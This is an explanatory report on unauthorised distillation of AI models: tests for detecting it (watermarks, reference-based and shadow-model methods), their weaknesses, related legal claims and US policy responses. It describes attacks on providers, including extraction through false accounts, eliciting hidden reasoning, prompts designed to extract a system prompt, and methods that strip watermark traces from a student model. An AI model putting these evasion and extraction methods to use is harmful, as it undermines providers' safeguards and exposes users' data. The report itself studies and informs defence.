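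A model's use of another model's name is weak evidence that it was trained on that model's outputs. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, and that 30% of other models do too because their training data included Claude's answers from the web. Using the name would then only double the odds that a model was distilled from Claude. A model that gives its own name may still have been distilled, since a copier can easily delete the teacher's name from the training data.

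The name may also come from instructions that an app adds to each request, or from a different model behind the interface. *KBF* (2026) proposes a way to check whether services that resell access provide the model they advertise. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot forwarded customers' requests to Claude without telling them, some people who thought they were questioning Moonshot's model were questioning Claude. If the developer has published the suspect model's weights, an owner can avoid this mistake by downloading them and running the model on its own machines.

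### The trace a watermark leaves

A watermark can rule out most of the innocent explanations. In a common design from 2023, the provider's software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before it chooses each new token. It then makes every green token slightly more likely. The lists change with the preceding words, so readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens.

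A student trained on this text learns some of the same preferences. To test a suspect, the owner collects T tokens of its output, counts the number g that are green, and calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where γ is the share of tokens that would be green by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the standard deviation. With T = 100,000, γ = 0.5 and g = 50,800, the surplus is 800, the standard deviation is about 158 and z is about 5.1. An innocent model would reach that score about once in five million tests. In a sample of only 1,000 tokens, the same 50.8% would give a z of 0.5, which means nothing.

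The null hypothesis in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) is that the suspect's output is independent of the key. The owner chose the key at random, so a model that never encountered marked text cannot systematically favour the green tokens, whatever web pages or training methods its developer used. The remaining innocent explanation for a positive result is that the developer collected marked answers that other people had posted online. The owner has to fix the key before testing, because someone who tried five million keys on an innocent model would expect to find one that gave a z of 5.1.

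The formula assumes that the scored tokens are independent, and repetition violates that assumption. If every choice appears ten times, 100,000 tokens contain only as much information as 10,000, and an apparent z of 5.1 should be 1.6.

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that fine-tuned students inherit a watermark, but also that testing for it can give false alarms. They tested models that had never been trained on marked text, scoring each combination of tokens only once. The average p-value should have been about 0.5, but through an API it was below 10⁻³⁰, because the prompts contained marked text and the models had repeated parts of it. When the researchers also ignored token sequences that appeared in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42.

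They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 100,000 questions and answers from Llama 2 and varied the share that carried the watermark. The table shows how much watermarked text was enough for detection.

| Access to the suspect | Owner knows which answers the copier received | Owner doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% (p < 10⁻³⁰) | 5% (p < 10⁻⁵) |
| Text through an API | 1% (p < 10⁻¹⁰) | 10% (p < 10⁻⁵) |

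The right-hand column is the more realistic case for copying through proxy networks. The API test scored 600,000 tokens and took roughly 10,000 queries, enough that the suspect model's developer might well notice.

A watermark is useful only if the provider applied it before the copying, as *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Claude's text now carries a watermark that Anthropic describes as a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that favours some tokens over others. The United Nations University reports that the marking covers the API and other Claude products worldwide, for models launched from 2 August 2026. Anthropic is adding it to earlier models too, though some may not carry it reliably at non-default sampling settings. The campaigns Anthropic counted up to July 2026 therefore probably collected mostly unmarked text.

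### Whether the trace survives removal

A watermark that identifies a model's own text may leave no measurable trace in a student model trained on that text. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained students on 200,000 answers from a teacher with 9 billion parameters. When the SynthID-Text watermark based each token choice on one preceding token, the students clearly inherited the watermark. When it used two preceding tokens, the researchers found no trace in a million tokens. Using more preceding tokens produces many more combinations, so each appears less often in the student's training data. Whether a student of Claude would inherit its watermark therefore depends partly on how Anthropic has configured it.

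Pan and colleagues also tried to remove the trace. Ordinary paraphrasing of the training answers weakened the strongest watermarks but did not remove them. For one of them, the p-value from 3,000 tokens rose from about 10⁻⁸¹ to 10⁻⁵, which is still strong evidence. Two methods that first estimated the secret rule removed the trace almost completely, leaving every p-value above 0.01. One rewrote the training data and made the student noticeably worse. The other corrected the finished student's word choices, and the student's test scores fell by less than 5% or improved.

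These experiments used small models and English text, so they don't show how well removal would work on a large laboratory's model. But Pan did the work as an intern at Zhipu, which suggests that at least one of the developers Anthropic later accused knew about these methods. A strong trace is still good evidence that a model was trained on the outputs, but a missing trace could mean either that it wasn't or that its owner removed the trace.

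Xu and colleagues try to make the trace easier for a student to learn by adapting antidistillation sampling, using a small proxy model to decide which green tokens to favour. The adjustment for a green token is q(1 − L), where q is the proxy's probability for that token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 30% gets an adjustment of 0.15, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets only 0.0005. The method therefore mostly favours tokens that a student is likely to use. At the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01, though one innocent model in a hundred could still produce the same result.

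None of these watermarks work on a student trained only on a teacher's scores. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the signal in the scores instead. Its grader adds up to 5 points out of 100 to good answers that follow a secret list of preferences, such as one way of organising a program over another, and subtracts up to 5 from good answers that do the opposite. All eight students trained this way scored higher for the secret preferences than any of the 100 comparison models, and the test flagged none of 40 models from other families. Further training designed to remove the preferences nearly erased them. A provider using this method would also slightly distort the scores it gives honest customers, unless it could identify the copier's requests.

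### Tests that need no watermark

An owner without a watermark can ask how probable the suspect finds the teacher's answers. The raw probability is misleading, because simple and predictable text is probable under almost any model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, therefore compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself, which they call the reference. For each candidate teacher, the score is

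score = loss of the reference − loss of the suspect

where the loss is the average of −log p over the tokens in the teacher's answers. Suppose the loss on teacher A's answers falls from 1.3 in the reference to 0.9 in the suspect, while the loss on teacher B's falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The suspect finds B's answers more probable, but it has moved further towards A, by 0.4 against 0.1. A is therefore the likelier teacher.

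Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, fine-tune 100 "shadow" models for comparison, 50 on the teacher's reasoning (the distilled group) and 50 on reference answers to the same questions. For each question, they calculate how probable the suspect's result would be in each group and take the logarithm of the ratio, then add up these logarithms across questions. A high total means the suspect behaves like the distilled group. The p-value is (1 + k)/(M + 1), where M is the number of independent shadow models and k is how many of them score at least as high as the suspect.

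| | Reference-based detection | Shadow-model test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Answers from several candidate teachers, and an earlier version of the suspect | Questions the copier is known to have trained on, the teacher's reasoning, and reference answers |
| Access to the suspect | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, or the next token the suspect would choose |
| Students tested | 19 made for the study, and 7 public models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.2-3B models trained for the study, with Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher |
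| Distilled models detected | 13 of 19, and 6 of 7 | All |
| False positives | 0 of 19, or 5 of 19 with an unfamiliar teacher; 0 of 7 public models | None, with an estimated rate of 2% |

Rawat and colleagues' method picked the right teacher for every model in both groups when the true teacher was on the list. It was less reliable at deciding whether any teacher on the list was responsible. That test requires the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by more than a threshold on two separate sets of prompts. It detected all 12 students of two reasoning models but only one of seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write long reasoning traces. The five false positives came from thresholds set without any students of the teacher in question. An owner that has trained students to estimate the leaked capability can reduce this problem by using them to set the threshold.

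The method also needs a suitable reference model. In one comparison, using a chat model's unrefined base version as the reference instead of the chat model itself reduced accuracy for one teacher from 100% to zero. Rawat and colleagues had no good reference for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so they used the much older GPT-2 XL. The test then ranked DeepSeek-R1 and the Chinese model QwQ as the likeliest teachers, which at face value would suggest that OpenAI copied DeepSeek. The researchers caution that those two models may have learned from OpenAI's o1, which scores too low in the test because its reasoning is hidden. They also found o1 among the leading candidates for DeepSeek-R1's teacher, but treat all these results as preliminary. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study and has accused DeepSeek of copying.

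Tests based on small quirks can also produce false alarms. The same study found that o1 and o3 use unusual text characters, and that models trained on their outputs do too. A test for these characters flagged all four models trained on o1's outputs, but also three of nine models that were probably unrelated to o1. The effects were smaller in those three, and the study treats the test as a cue rather than proof.

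Chen and Du's perfect result comes from an easier setting. The shadow models shared the suspects' base model and training procedure, which an owner would rarely know. The innocent models had learned from reference answers, not from another model's reasoning. The study did not test a developer that legitimately distilled an open model, whose model might look more like the guilty models than the innocent ones. An owner could test this by adding shadow models trained on an open model's reasoning.

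The number of shadow models also limits how strong the evidence can be. With 50 independent ones, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. A p-value of one in a million would require almost a million of them. A watermark test can reach that level without training any shadow models, because the random key provides the comparison.

### Hard cases

Reference-based detection usually can't be used on a closed suspect because the owner can't see its token probabilities. Chen and Du's next-token version needs only text, but it feeds the suspect part of the teacher's answer and checks which token comes next, which some APIs don't allow. The watermark test still works, though it needs more marked training data. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) reports a test for a related problem, whether particular data appeared in a commercial model's training, with results that rival several methods that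 have full access to the model. Such a test could show that a suspect was trained on certain text, but not necessarily that the text came from the teacher's API.

Training a student on several teachers' outputs weakens the trace each teacher leaves. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers with different watermarks, the p-value for one watermark rose from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 and the other from 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸. With more teachers, detection became even harder, while the student performed just as well. Rawat and colleagues assume a single teacher. If two contributed equally, their scores would probably be close, and the test could miss both because it requires one score to be clearly higher than the rest.

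Rewriting the answers before training can also make these tests less reliable. Chen and Du's test still flagged models trained on paraphrased reasoning, but their scores fell between those of models trained on the original reasoning and those of models not trained on it. Training new shadow models on similarly paraphrased text separated the groups again, though an owner would have to guess how the copier had paraphrased the answers. Rawat and colleagues don't know whether their method would identify the model that wrote the answers or the one that rewrote them.

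The shadow-model test mostly fails if the laboratory bought transcripts from a reseller, because the owner doesn't know which conversations it bought. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) found a pattern that could partly help: distilled models choose more of their words with near certainty when answering questions from their training data. An owner with the suspect's token probabilities could look for this pattern to identify logged questions that the suspect had seen. Watermarks and reference-based detection don't require the owner to know which conversations were bought. Rawat and colleagues' method identified teachers accurately even when they trained the students on mathematics and tested them with programming prompts. Neither watermarks nor reference-based detection would show whether the laboratory queried the teacher directly or bought the transcripts.

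Most of a large laboratory's training doesn't use the teacher's outputs. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student again on text written by people, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the trace was weaker but still detectable. But large laboratories follow fine-tuning with extensive reinforcement learning, and Rawat and colleagues validated their method only on models whose distillation came last. Their method also failed to identify R1 as the teacher of any of the public models when it used only R1's final answers, without the reasoning traces. Claude's owner has the full traces, but a copier that collected only summaries or final answers didn't train on them. The owner should therefore test with the kind of text the copier received.

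### Model tests and account logs as evidence

The more harm a mistake would do, the stronger the evidence has to be. For example, an owner can start an investigation based on a result that would be reckless to publish.

| Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|
| The suspect uses the teacher's name | An internal decision to run better tests |
| A shadow-model result at p = 0.02 | An internal decision, such as checking related accounts more closely |
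| A clear reference-based match | An internal decision, or part of a public accusation if outsiders repeat it and account evidence agrees |
| A strong watermark trace, with a key fixed in advance | A public accusation that the model learned from the teacher's text, and technical evidence in a court claim |
| Account logs that lead to the developer | A public accusation of forbidden access, and evidence in a court claim about who received the answers |

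Account logs record which accounts received which answers and may reveal who controlled them, but they can't show what happened to the answers afterwards. Model tests can find a watermark trace, which is good evidence that a model learned from Claude's text, but they can't show how the developer got that text. It may have come from a reseller or the open web. A claim that a company copied Claude through false accounts therefore needs both kinds of evidence.

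Outsiders can check a test of the suspect model more easily than a provider's logs, which come from the accuser's own systems and contain customers' private data. If the suspect model's weights are open, anyone can download it and repeat a published test. A watermark test, however, requires the key, and publishing the key would make the watermark easier to remove. The owner could instead give the key to an independent examiner, along with proof that it chose the key before testing.

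A provider could also connect the two kinds of evidence by using a separate watermark key for a suspected group of accounts. Answers to ordinary customers would not carry that key, so a trace of it in a rival's model would be hard to explain by text on the open web and would show that the model had learned from answers sent to those accounts. If the accounts belonged to a reseller with several customers, the provider would still need other evidence to show how the answers reached the developer. The method would fail if the group's answers made up too little of the training data to leave a measurable trace.

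## Intellectual property exposure and legal remedies

A model's owner has to list what the copier received before it can choose a legal claim, because the law treats ordinary answers, hidden reasoning traces and strangers' email addresses differently. The list should also include system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message.

| What may have left | Who has rights in it | Was it secret? | What agreement covered it |
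|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | Usually the customer, if anyone | No, because any customer could get similar ones | The provider's terms |
| Reasoning traces | Unclear if the provider never meant to release them | Yes, if the provider hid them | The provider's terms |
| System prompts | Whoever wrote them, either the provider or a business customer | Sometimes, though Anthropic publishes those for its chat apps | The provider's terms, or the business's terms with its own users |
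| Grading judgements | Usually the customer | Not a single score, but perhaps a large set | The provider's terms |
| Customers' data | The people and companies it came from | Often | Their agreement with the copier, if the copier forwarded it |

Ordinary answers usually make up most of the material copied in an extraction campaign, and the model's owner has the weakest claim to them. OpenAI assigns its rights in them to the customer. Some providers assign rights only to customers who follow the terms, so they could argue that a copier never owned the answers. That argument would help them little if no intellectual property rights existed in the answers.

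Whether a reasoning trace counts as secret depends on how the copier got it. Moonshot allegedly recovered reasoning that Anthropic had deliberately hidden. Alibaba allegedly asked Claude to include its reasoning in its answers, and a court might see that as a customer receiving the output it requested.

### Customers' data that reached Claude

Some of the exposed data belonged to people who had no dealings with Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its replies as their own. DeepSeek looked for customers using programming tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode and forwarded requests from some of them. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, but saved their sessions and later replayed them through Claude.

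The most sensitive examples come from Chinese and Russian institutions. A Moonshot customer who Anthropic believes has links to China's military uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese firms. DeepSeek forwarded login details for a Russian government database, along with the work of engineers building a case-management system for Chinese police. All of these users apparently thought they were using a Chinese model, but their data went to an American company.

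Anthropic says these practices probably broke privacy laws and the developers' own terms. Chinese law generally requires a company to get separate consent before giving someone's personal information to another company or sending it abroad. European law requires companies to tell people who will receive their data, which matters because many of the forwarded requests came through routing services that Europeans and Americans commonly use. In Xiaomi's case, Anthropic has no indication that Americans' data was exposed. Customers could also complain that they paid for one model and received another.

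These claims belong to the customers, not to Anthropic. Anthropic has its own legal problem because it holds personal data and business secrets from people who never agreed to its terms, and it learned enough from that data to publish the examples above. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers. A business that gave passwords to one of these services during the period should replace them without waiting for a notice.

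### Breach of contract

To win a contract claim, the owner has to show that the parties had a valid agreement, that the owner kept its side, that the other party broke the agreement, and that the breach caused a loss. The owner doesn't have to show that the answers were secret or that it owned them. The terms forbid training a competing model, and Toner notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all judged that the campaigns they disclosed in February violated their contracts.

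A contract claim is difficult because the owner must find someone the contract binds. If a reseller opened the accounts, the reseller accepted the terms, not the laboratory. The owner could argue that the reseller acted as the laboratory's agent, or sue the laboratory for persuading the reseller to break its agreement, but both approaches require evidence of what the two said to each other. A laboratory that bought transcripts from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did, may have had no agreement with the owner at all.

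Winning against a foreign company may also achieve little. Chinese courts enforce a foreign judgment only under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity. They more readily enforce foreign arbitration awards because China has joined the New York Convention, so an owner whose terms require arbitration may have a better chance of enforcing a win. Alibaba, which has an American stock-market listing and a cloud business in the United States, has more to lose there than a start-up with no American assets.

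A copier could also argue that copyright law overrides the terms. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against a company that collected public posts, partly because X was using its terms to claim copyright-like control over posts that its users owned. An AI company faces a similar objection if it restricts how answers it has assigned to customers can be used. It can reply that its terms restrict competition rather than copying itself, since customers may copy the answers for almost any other purpose.

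### Trade secrets

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal law for trade secret lawsuits, the owner must show that the information was valuable because others did not know it, that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and that the defendant wrongfully acquired, used or disclosed it. The Act expressly permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by studying it. It forbids "improper means", which include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. A laboratory that studied Claude would have a good defence if it had opened its account honestly, but a much weaker one if it had lied about who it was.

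*Compulife v. Newman* is the most useful precedent for an owner. Compulife ran a database of life insurance premiums and let anyone look up individual quotes on its website. A competitor had a hacker automatically collect more than 43 million quotes. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking enough public quotes could amount to misappropriating the secret database behind them, and in 2024 it upheld a finding that the competitor had done so by improper means. An AI company could similarly argue that making individual answers available to any customer does not make 28 million of them available.

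The comparison fails in one important respect. Compulife's competitor obtained a large part of the database itself, whereas a distilled student contains none of the teacher's parameters, and the laboratory may have gained only a small part of the teacher's capabilities. The teacher's owner therefore has to identify exactly which secret it lost. Toner suggests that if distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, a court could treat that as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. The owner could also claim hidden reasoning traces as the secret, since it can point to the measures it took to conceal them.

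*OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical* applies the trade secret theory to system prompts. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, alleged in a February 2025 complaint that a founder of Pathway, a Canadian competitor, used a doctor's professional identity number to get access, then sent prompts designed to make the model reveal its instructions. The complaint shows how a company might argue such a case, but it is only one side's account and sets no precedent. A system prompt is easier to define as a secret than a skill such as programming, because the owner can show the court the text.

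Breaking a contract may not be enough to make reverse engineering improper. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California held that a company's breach of a software licence banning reverse engineering did not by itself amount to improper means. An owner would therefore do better to rely on the false identities than on the breach.

A defendant's location abroad is less of an obstacle under the Act than in a contract claim, because the Act covers foreign conduct if someone did something in the United States to further the misappropriation. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court let Motorola recover damages for Hytera's worldwide sales because the Chinese company had promoted its products at American trade shows. An owner could argue that drawing answers from servers in the United States also qualifies, though collecting damages would still be difficult.

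### Copyright

Copyright is probably the weakest of the main claims. The provider would have to own a valid copyright and prove that the defendant copied original expression from the work. American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so an answer that a model writes on its own has no copyright. If a customer contributed enough of the writing to hold a copyright, the provider's terms usually let the customer keep it.

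The owner has a better copyright claim to a system prompt its employees wrote, if the text is long and original enough. But the remedy would cover the copying of that text, not the programming ability the copier wanted. Someone who collects only answers and scores may not have copied anything that copyright protects.

### False identities and stolen cards

In an ordinary fraud claim, the provider has to prove that the defendant knowingly made a false statement about something important, and that the provider relied on the statement and lost something as a result. The false registration details in the provider's records may prove much of this. The defendant will answer that the provider received its normal price, so the lie cost it nothing, and that the reseller told the lie.

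The first answer is weaker in a criminal case. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who lies to obtain a contract can be guilty of wire fraud even without intending to cause the other side a financial loss. The scheme must still aim at money or property, and it is unclear whether a model's answers count as property. Only the government can prosecute wire fraud. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China recommended referring distillation cases to the Justice Department, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

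Using stolen payment cards or API keys is a crime whatever the purchaser does with the model's answers. But the main victims are the cardholder, the bank and the owner of the key, and a provider that refunds the charges can recover only that amount. Stealing $10,000 in API credit is legally a $10,000 theft, even if the thief uses the credit to train a valuable model.

### How a block changes the legal position

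The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. A company can sue under it after losing at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating. Someone who copied a model through a working account will say they had authorisation, but this is much harder to claim if the company had clearly blocked their access.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after being told to stop. The company ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place, and it used their Facebook accounts with their permission. In December 2008, Facebook sent it a letter demanding that it stop, and also blocked its IP address. Power Ventures switched to other addresses and carried on. The court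 did not hold it liable under the Act for what it did before receiving the letter. Until then, it could reasonably have thought that its users' permission was enough, and breaking Facebook's terms did not by itself make the access unlawful.

The letter mattered more than the IP block because, as the court observed, someone who gets around a block may not know that the owner has withdrawn permission, or may think that another person on the same connection caused the block. Banning 5,000 anonymous accounts has the same weakness, since the ban notices go to a reseller's disposable email addresses. An owner that has identified a laboratory should therefore write to it directly and withdraw permission for the laboratory, its subsidiaries and anyone acting for them, through any account or intermediary. If the traffic continues, the owner can use the letter to show when the unauthorised access began.

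Sending the letter also alerts the copier that it has been found, which conflicts with watching a campaign to find more accounts. But waiting carries legal risk. If the provider knew about the campaign for weeks and kept taking the copier's money, the copier could argue that the provider had tolerated the copying, and that a company serious about secrecy would have stopped the leak. The provider's record of why it waited would help to answer both arguments.

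Two later decisions narrow the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Act because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. It described access as a gate that is either up or down. A customer with a valid account who trains a forbidden model on the answers seems to be in the officer's position, while a laboratory that returns under a false name after a ban is trying to pass a gate that is down. The Court left open whether a contract or policy can bar access without a technical barrier, so a rule against customers in China might not be enough by itself.

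In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court held that collecting profiles that anyone could view without logging in probably did not break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, even after LinkedIn had sent a letter and put up technical barriers. The decision would help someone who copied a chatbot that works without an account, but it would do little for users of a paid API. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

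Even a clear win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act may not cover the owner's legal fees. Facebook was awarded only about $80,000 in compensation from Power Ventures, because the Act mostly covers the cost of responding to the intrusion, not the value of what the defendant learned. A court order to stop the extraction is more useful, and the owner can also show it to the cloud companies and aggregators that carry the traffic.

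### European and Chinese law

European trade-secret law also permits people to study and test a product they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to extract its secrets. A ban in the provider's terms could therefore have more legal effect in Europe than it did in *Aqua Connect*. The European Union gives database makers a separate right against large-scale extraction, but it probably wouldn't cover a model's answers, because the EU's highest court has held that the right protects investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data.

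Chinese law may protect American companies more than they expect. A revision of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law that took effect in October 2025 forbids businesses to use fraud, evasion of technical controls or similar means to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. False accounts seem to fit that description. A foreign company would still have to convince a Chinese court that it suffered harm in a market where it refuses to sell, and it might have to hand over its logs as evidence.

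No American developer appears eager to sue over distillation. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that the companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. That is plausible, but the companies may also be reluctant because a lawsuit would let the defendant demand documents about their own training data.

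### What the copied answers are worth

A successful claim leads to an argument about money. Suppose a copier pays for 10 million exchanges at five cents each. The answers save it $6 million of its own research. The owner loses customers who would have brought it $8 million in profit, and has to cut prices for the remaining ones a month earlier than it otherwise would, which costs another $7 million. The copier makes $4 million in extra profit, $3 million of it from the owner's former customers and $1 million from customers in China, where the owner doesn't sell. (All of these figures are invented.)

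| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price of the queries | $0.5 million |
| Research cost avoided | $6 million |
| Lost sales | $8 million |
| Lost lead time | $7 million |
| Copier's gain | $4 million |

The price of the queries is the smallest figure because it covers only the answers and permission to use them as the terms allow. The owner doesn't sell permission to train a competing model for five cents a query, and might not sell it at any price. If the copier paid with its own money, the owner has already received the $500,000, so that money isn't a loss.

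The owner also can't add up the other four. Federal trade-secret law lets it recover its actual loss, plus any gain to the copier that the loss doesn't already include. In this example, the owner's $15 million loss already includes the sales that earned the copier $3 million from former customers. The owner can therefore add only the copier's $1 million from China, for a total of $16 million. Companies like Anthropic don't sell in China, so a Chinese developer's profits at home can't come from sales those companies lost.

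Courts disagree about whether damages for trade secret theft can include the research costs that the copier avoided. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), a federal appeals court threw out a $285 million award based on a competitor's saved development costs, because the secret had kept its value for its owner and a court order had stopped further use. Other appeals courts have accepted such awards. The measure suits model extraction well, since a copier may save a great deal of work before it has sold anything. But the award must cover only the capability that leaked. If the copier could have gained most of that capability by training on an open model's answers, the saving is only the cost of closing the remaining gap, not the copied model's whole training budget.

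A court can instead award a reasonable royalty, the price the two sides would have agreed for a licence. That price is hard to estimate when the owner refuses to license its model to competitors and the copier could have trained on other models instead. The value of lead time is also hard to estimate, because other laboratories may have been about to catch up independently. An owner that has trained its own student models on the logged exchanges at least has a measurement to start from, and can present a range of estimates.

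### What the American government has done

In April 2026 the American government offered mostly promises. In a memorandum on 23 April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy promised to help with information sharing, develop best practices and explore measures to hold foreign copiers accountable. The memorandum named no company, Defense One reported. A day later, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and it sent a formal message to Beijing, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Uren thought these steps were reasonable but too weak to stop the copying, and compared them to 20 years of ineffective American responses to Chinese intellectual property theft.

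A presidential memorandum followed on 5 June. Caixin Global reports that it requires government agencies to form partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI from malicious distillation. Neither memorandum imposes a penalty, and the proposals that would were still in Congress in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Introduced | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House) | 15 April | List copiers publicly and allow sanctions | A House committee approved it on 22 April |
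| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (Senate) | 23 July | Help AI companies work together against such threats | Introduced |
| BLADE Act (Senate) | 5 August | Require sanctions and export restrictions | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee |
| Guidance on distillation attacks | October | Have NIST write guidance for companies | Proposed |

The House bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which foreign organisations had copied American models or run networks of false accounts. Officials from several agencies would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, the department's register of foreign organisations that cannot receive certain American goods and technology without a licence. The president could also freeze their American assets and ban dealings with them (IAPS, *AI Distillation Attacks*). In mid-November the bill's supporters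 were still waiting for it to pass. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a student article, called on the government to pass it.

Senators Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, went further with the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act). It would require the department to add the copiers it identified to the Entity List within 210 days, and the president to block their property. The president could grant a waiver only after certifying to Congress that it was in the national interest and explaining why.

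Just Security's analysis, which predates the Senate bill, gives a good reason to prefer the House version. If the aim is to make a laboratory stop, the government can bargain with a sanction that the president can postpone or trade for a promise. Automatic sanctions remove most of that bargaining power, although the waiver restores some of it. However, a president who doesn't want to upset a trade negotiation may never impose optional sanctions.

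A more basic problem with both bills is their reliance on terms of service. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that the House definition of model extraction relies heavily on violations of these private contracts, which differ between companies and change often. It prefers a definition that combines deliberate account fraud with systematic extraction. The same objection applies to the Senate bill, where breaking a term against training on outputs is enough by itself. An American company could therefore change who is liable to federal sanctions by changing its terms of service.

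The Senate bill also applies beyond China. Its definition of a "person of concern" includes any foreign person who carries out such an attack. A French start-up that trained on Claude's answers under its own name could therefore qualify, while an American start-up that trained on them through false accounts could not. The bill lets officials infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, timing, concentration on particular skills and use of coordinated accounts, but an honest benchmarking firm's queries can have all four features. The bill excludes anyone who obeys the owner's terms, and the department could weigh other evidence before naming a company.

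The Senate bill's best chance of passing soon was the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In November, lawmakers circulated possible additions to the defence bill that included some of the Senate bill's provisions (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. She doesn't mention the BLADE Act, so its place in the package is unconfirmed. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them under new Democratic majorities.

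The other two proposals carry no penalties. Senator Jim Banks introduced the July bill with Adam Schiff, and Banks's office presented it as a way for companies to defend themselves together. The October proposal would have NIST write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Entity listings and the gap in export controls

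The Commerce Department can put a laboratory on the Entity List without a new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, the department had not done so over distillation. On 23 November it added the data-centre company Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia after a long investigation into chip smuggling. Alibaba is on a different list, the Pentagon's register of Chinese military companies.

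Two of the companies that Anthropic accuses were already on the Entity List for other reasons, SenseTime since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025. If Anthropic is right about them, being listed did not stop either from copying. A listing mainly restricts goods, software and technology that American companies export, and the Commerce Department has long treated remote use of software on a provider's servers as a service that these rules generally don't cover. Full blocking sanctions would also forbid payments and contracts. Just Security points out that they would create difficulties for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

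Supporters of the House bill describe distillation as a loophole in chip controls. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that favours a hard line on China, argues that Chinese developers get around those controls by distilling American models instead of training their own. The controls restrict who can buy advanced chips, and an interim rule of 16 November addresses Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Neither measure stops a developer from buying answers that an American company computed on the same chips. Anthropic and OpenAI refuse Chinese customers under their own policies.

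The loophole is narrower than FDD Action suggests, because a copier still needs its own chips, especially for reinforcement learning. Uren considers chip restrictions the government's most effective tool and criticises the April memorandum for leaving them out. The three chip bills attached to the defence package would partly address his complaint, and may hinder copiers more than any bill that mentions distillation.

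### Whether unauthorised distillation is theft

Senator Bill Hagerty's office describes distillation by foreign adversaries as stealing the proprietary capabilities of American companies. The argument for calling it stealing rests mostly on deception. A copier that uses false names obtains something the owner had refused to sell it, uses it to take the owner's customers, and avoids much of the cost the owner paid. If competitors can do this freely, companies have less reason to pay for research. American law also treats some copying as theft, since stealing a trade secret is a federal crime even when the owner still has the original.

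One objection is that reverse engineering is lawful and often useful. Competitors buy each other's cars and take them apart, and customers benefit. The comparison supports distillation as a technique, but it doesn't justify using stolen payment cards or false names. It also doesn't settle how much the deception matters when its main purpose was to get around a ban the owner chose to impose.

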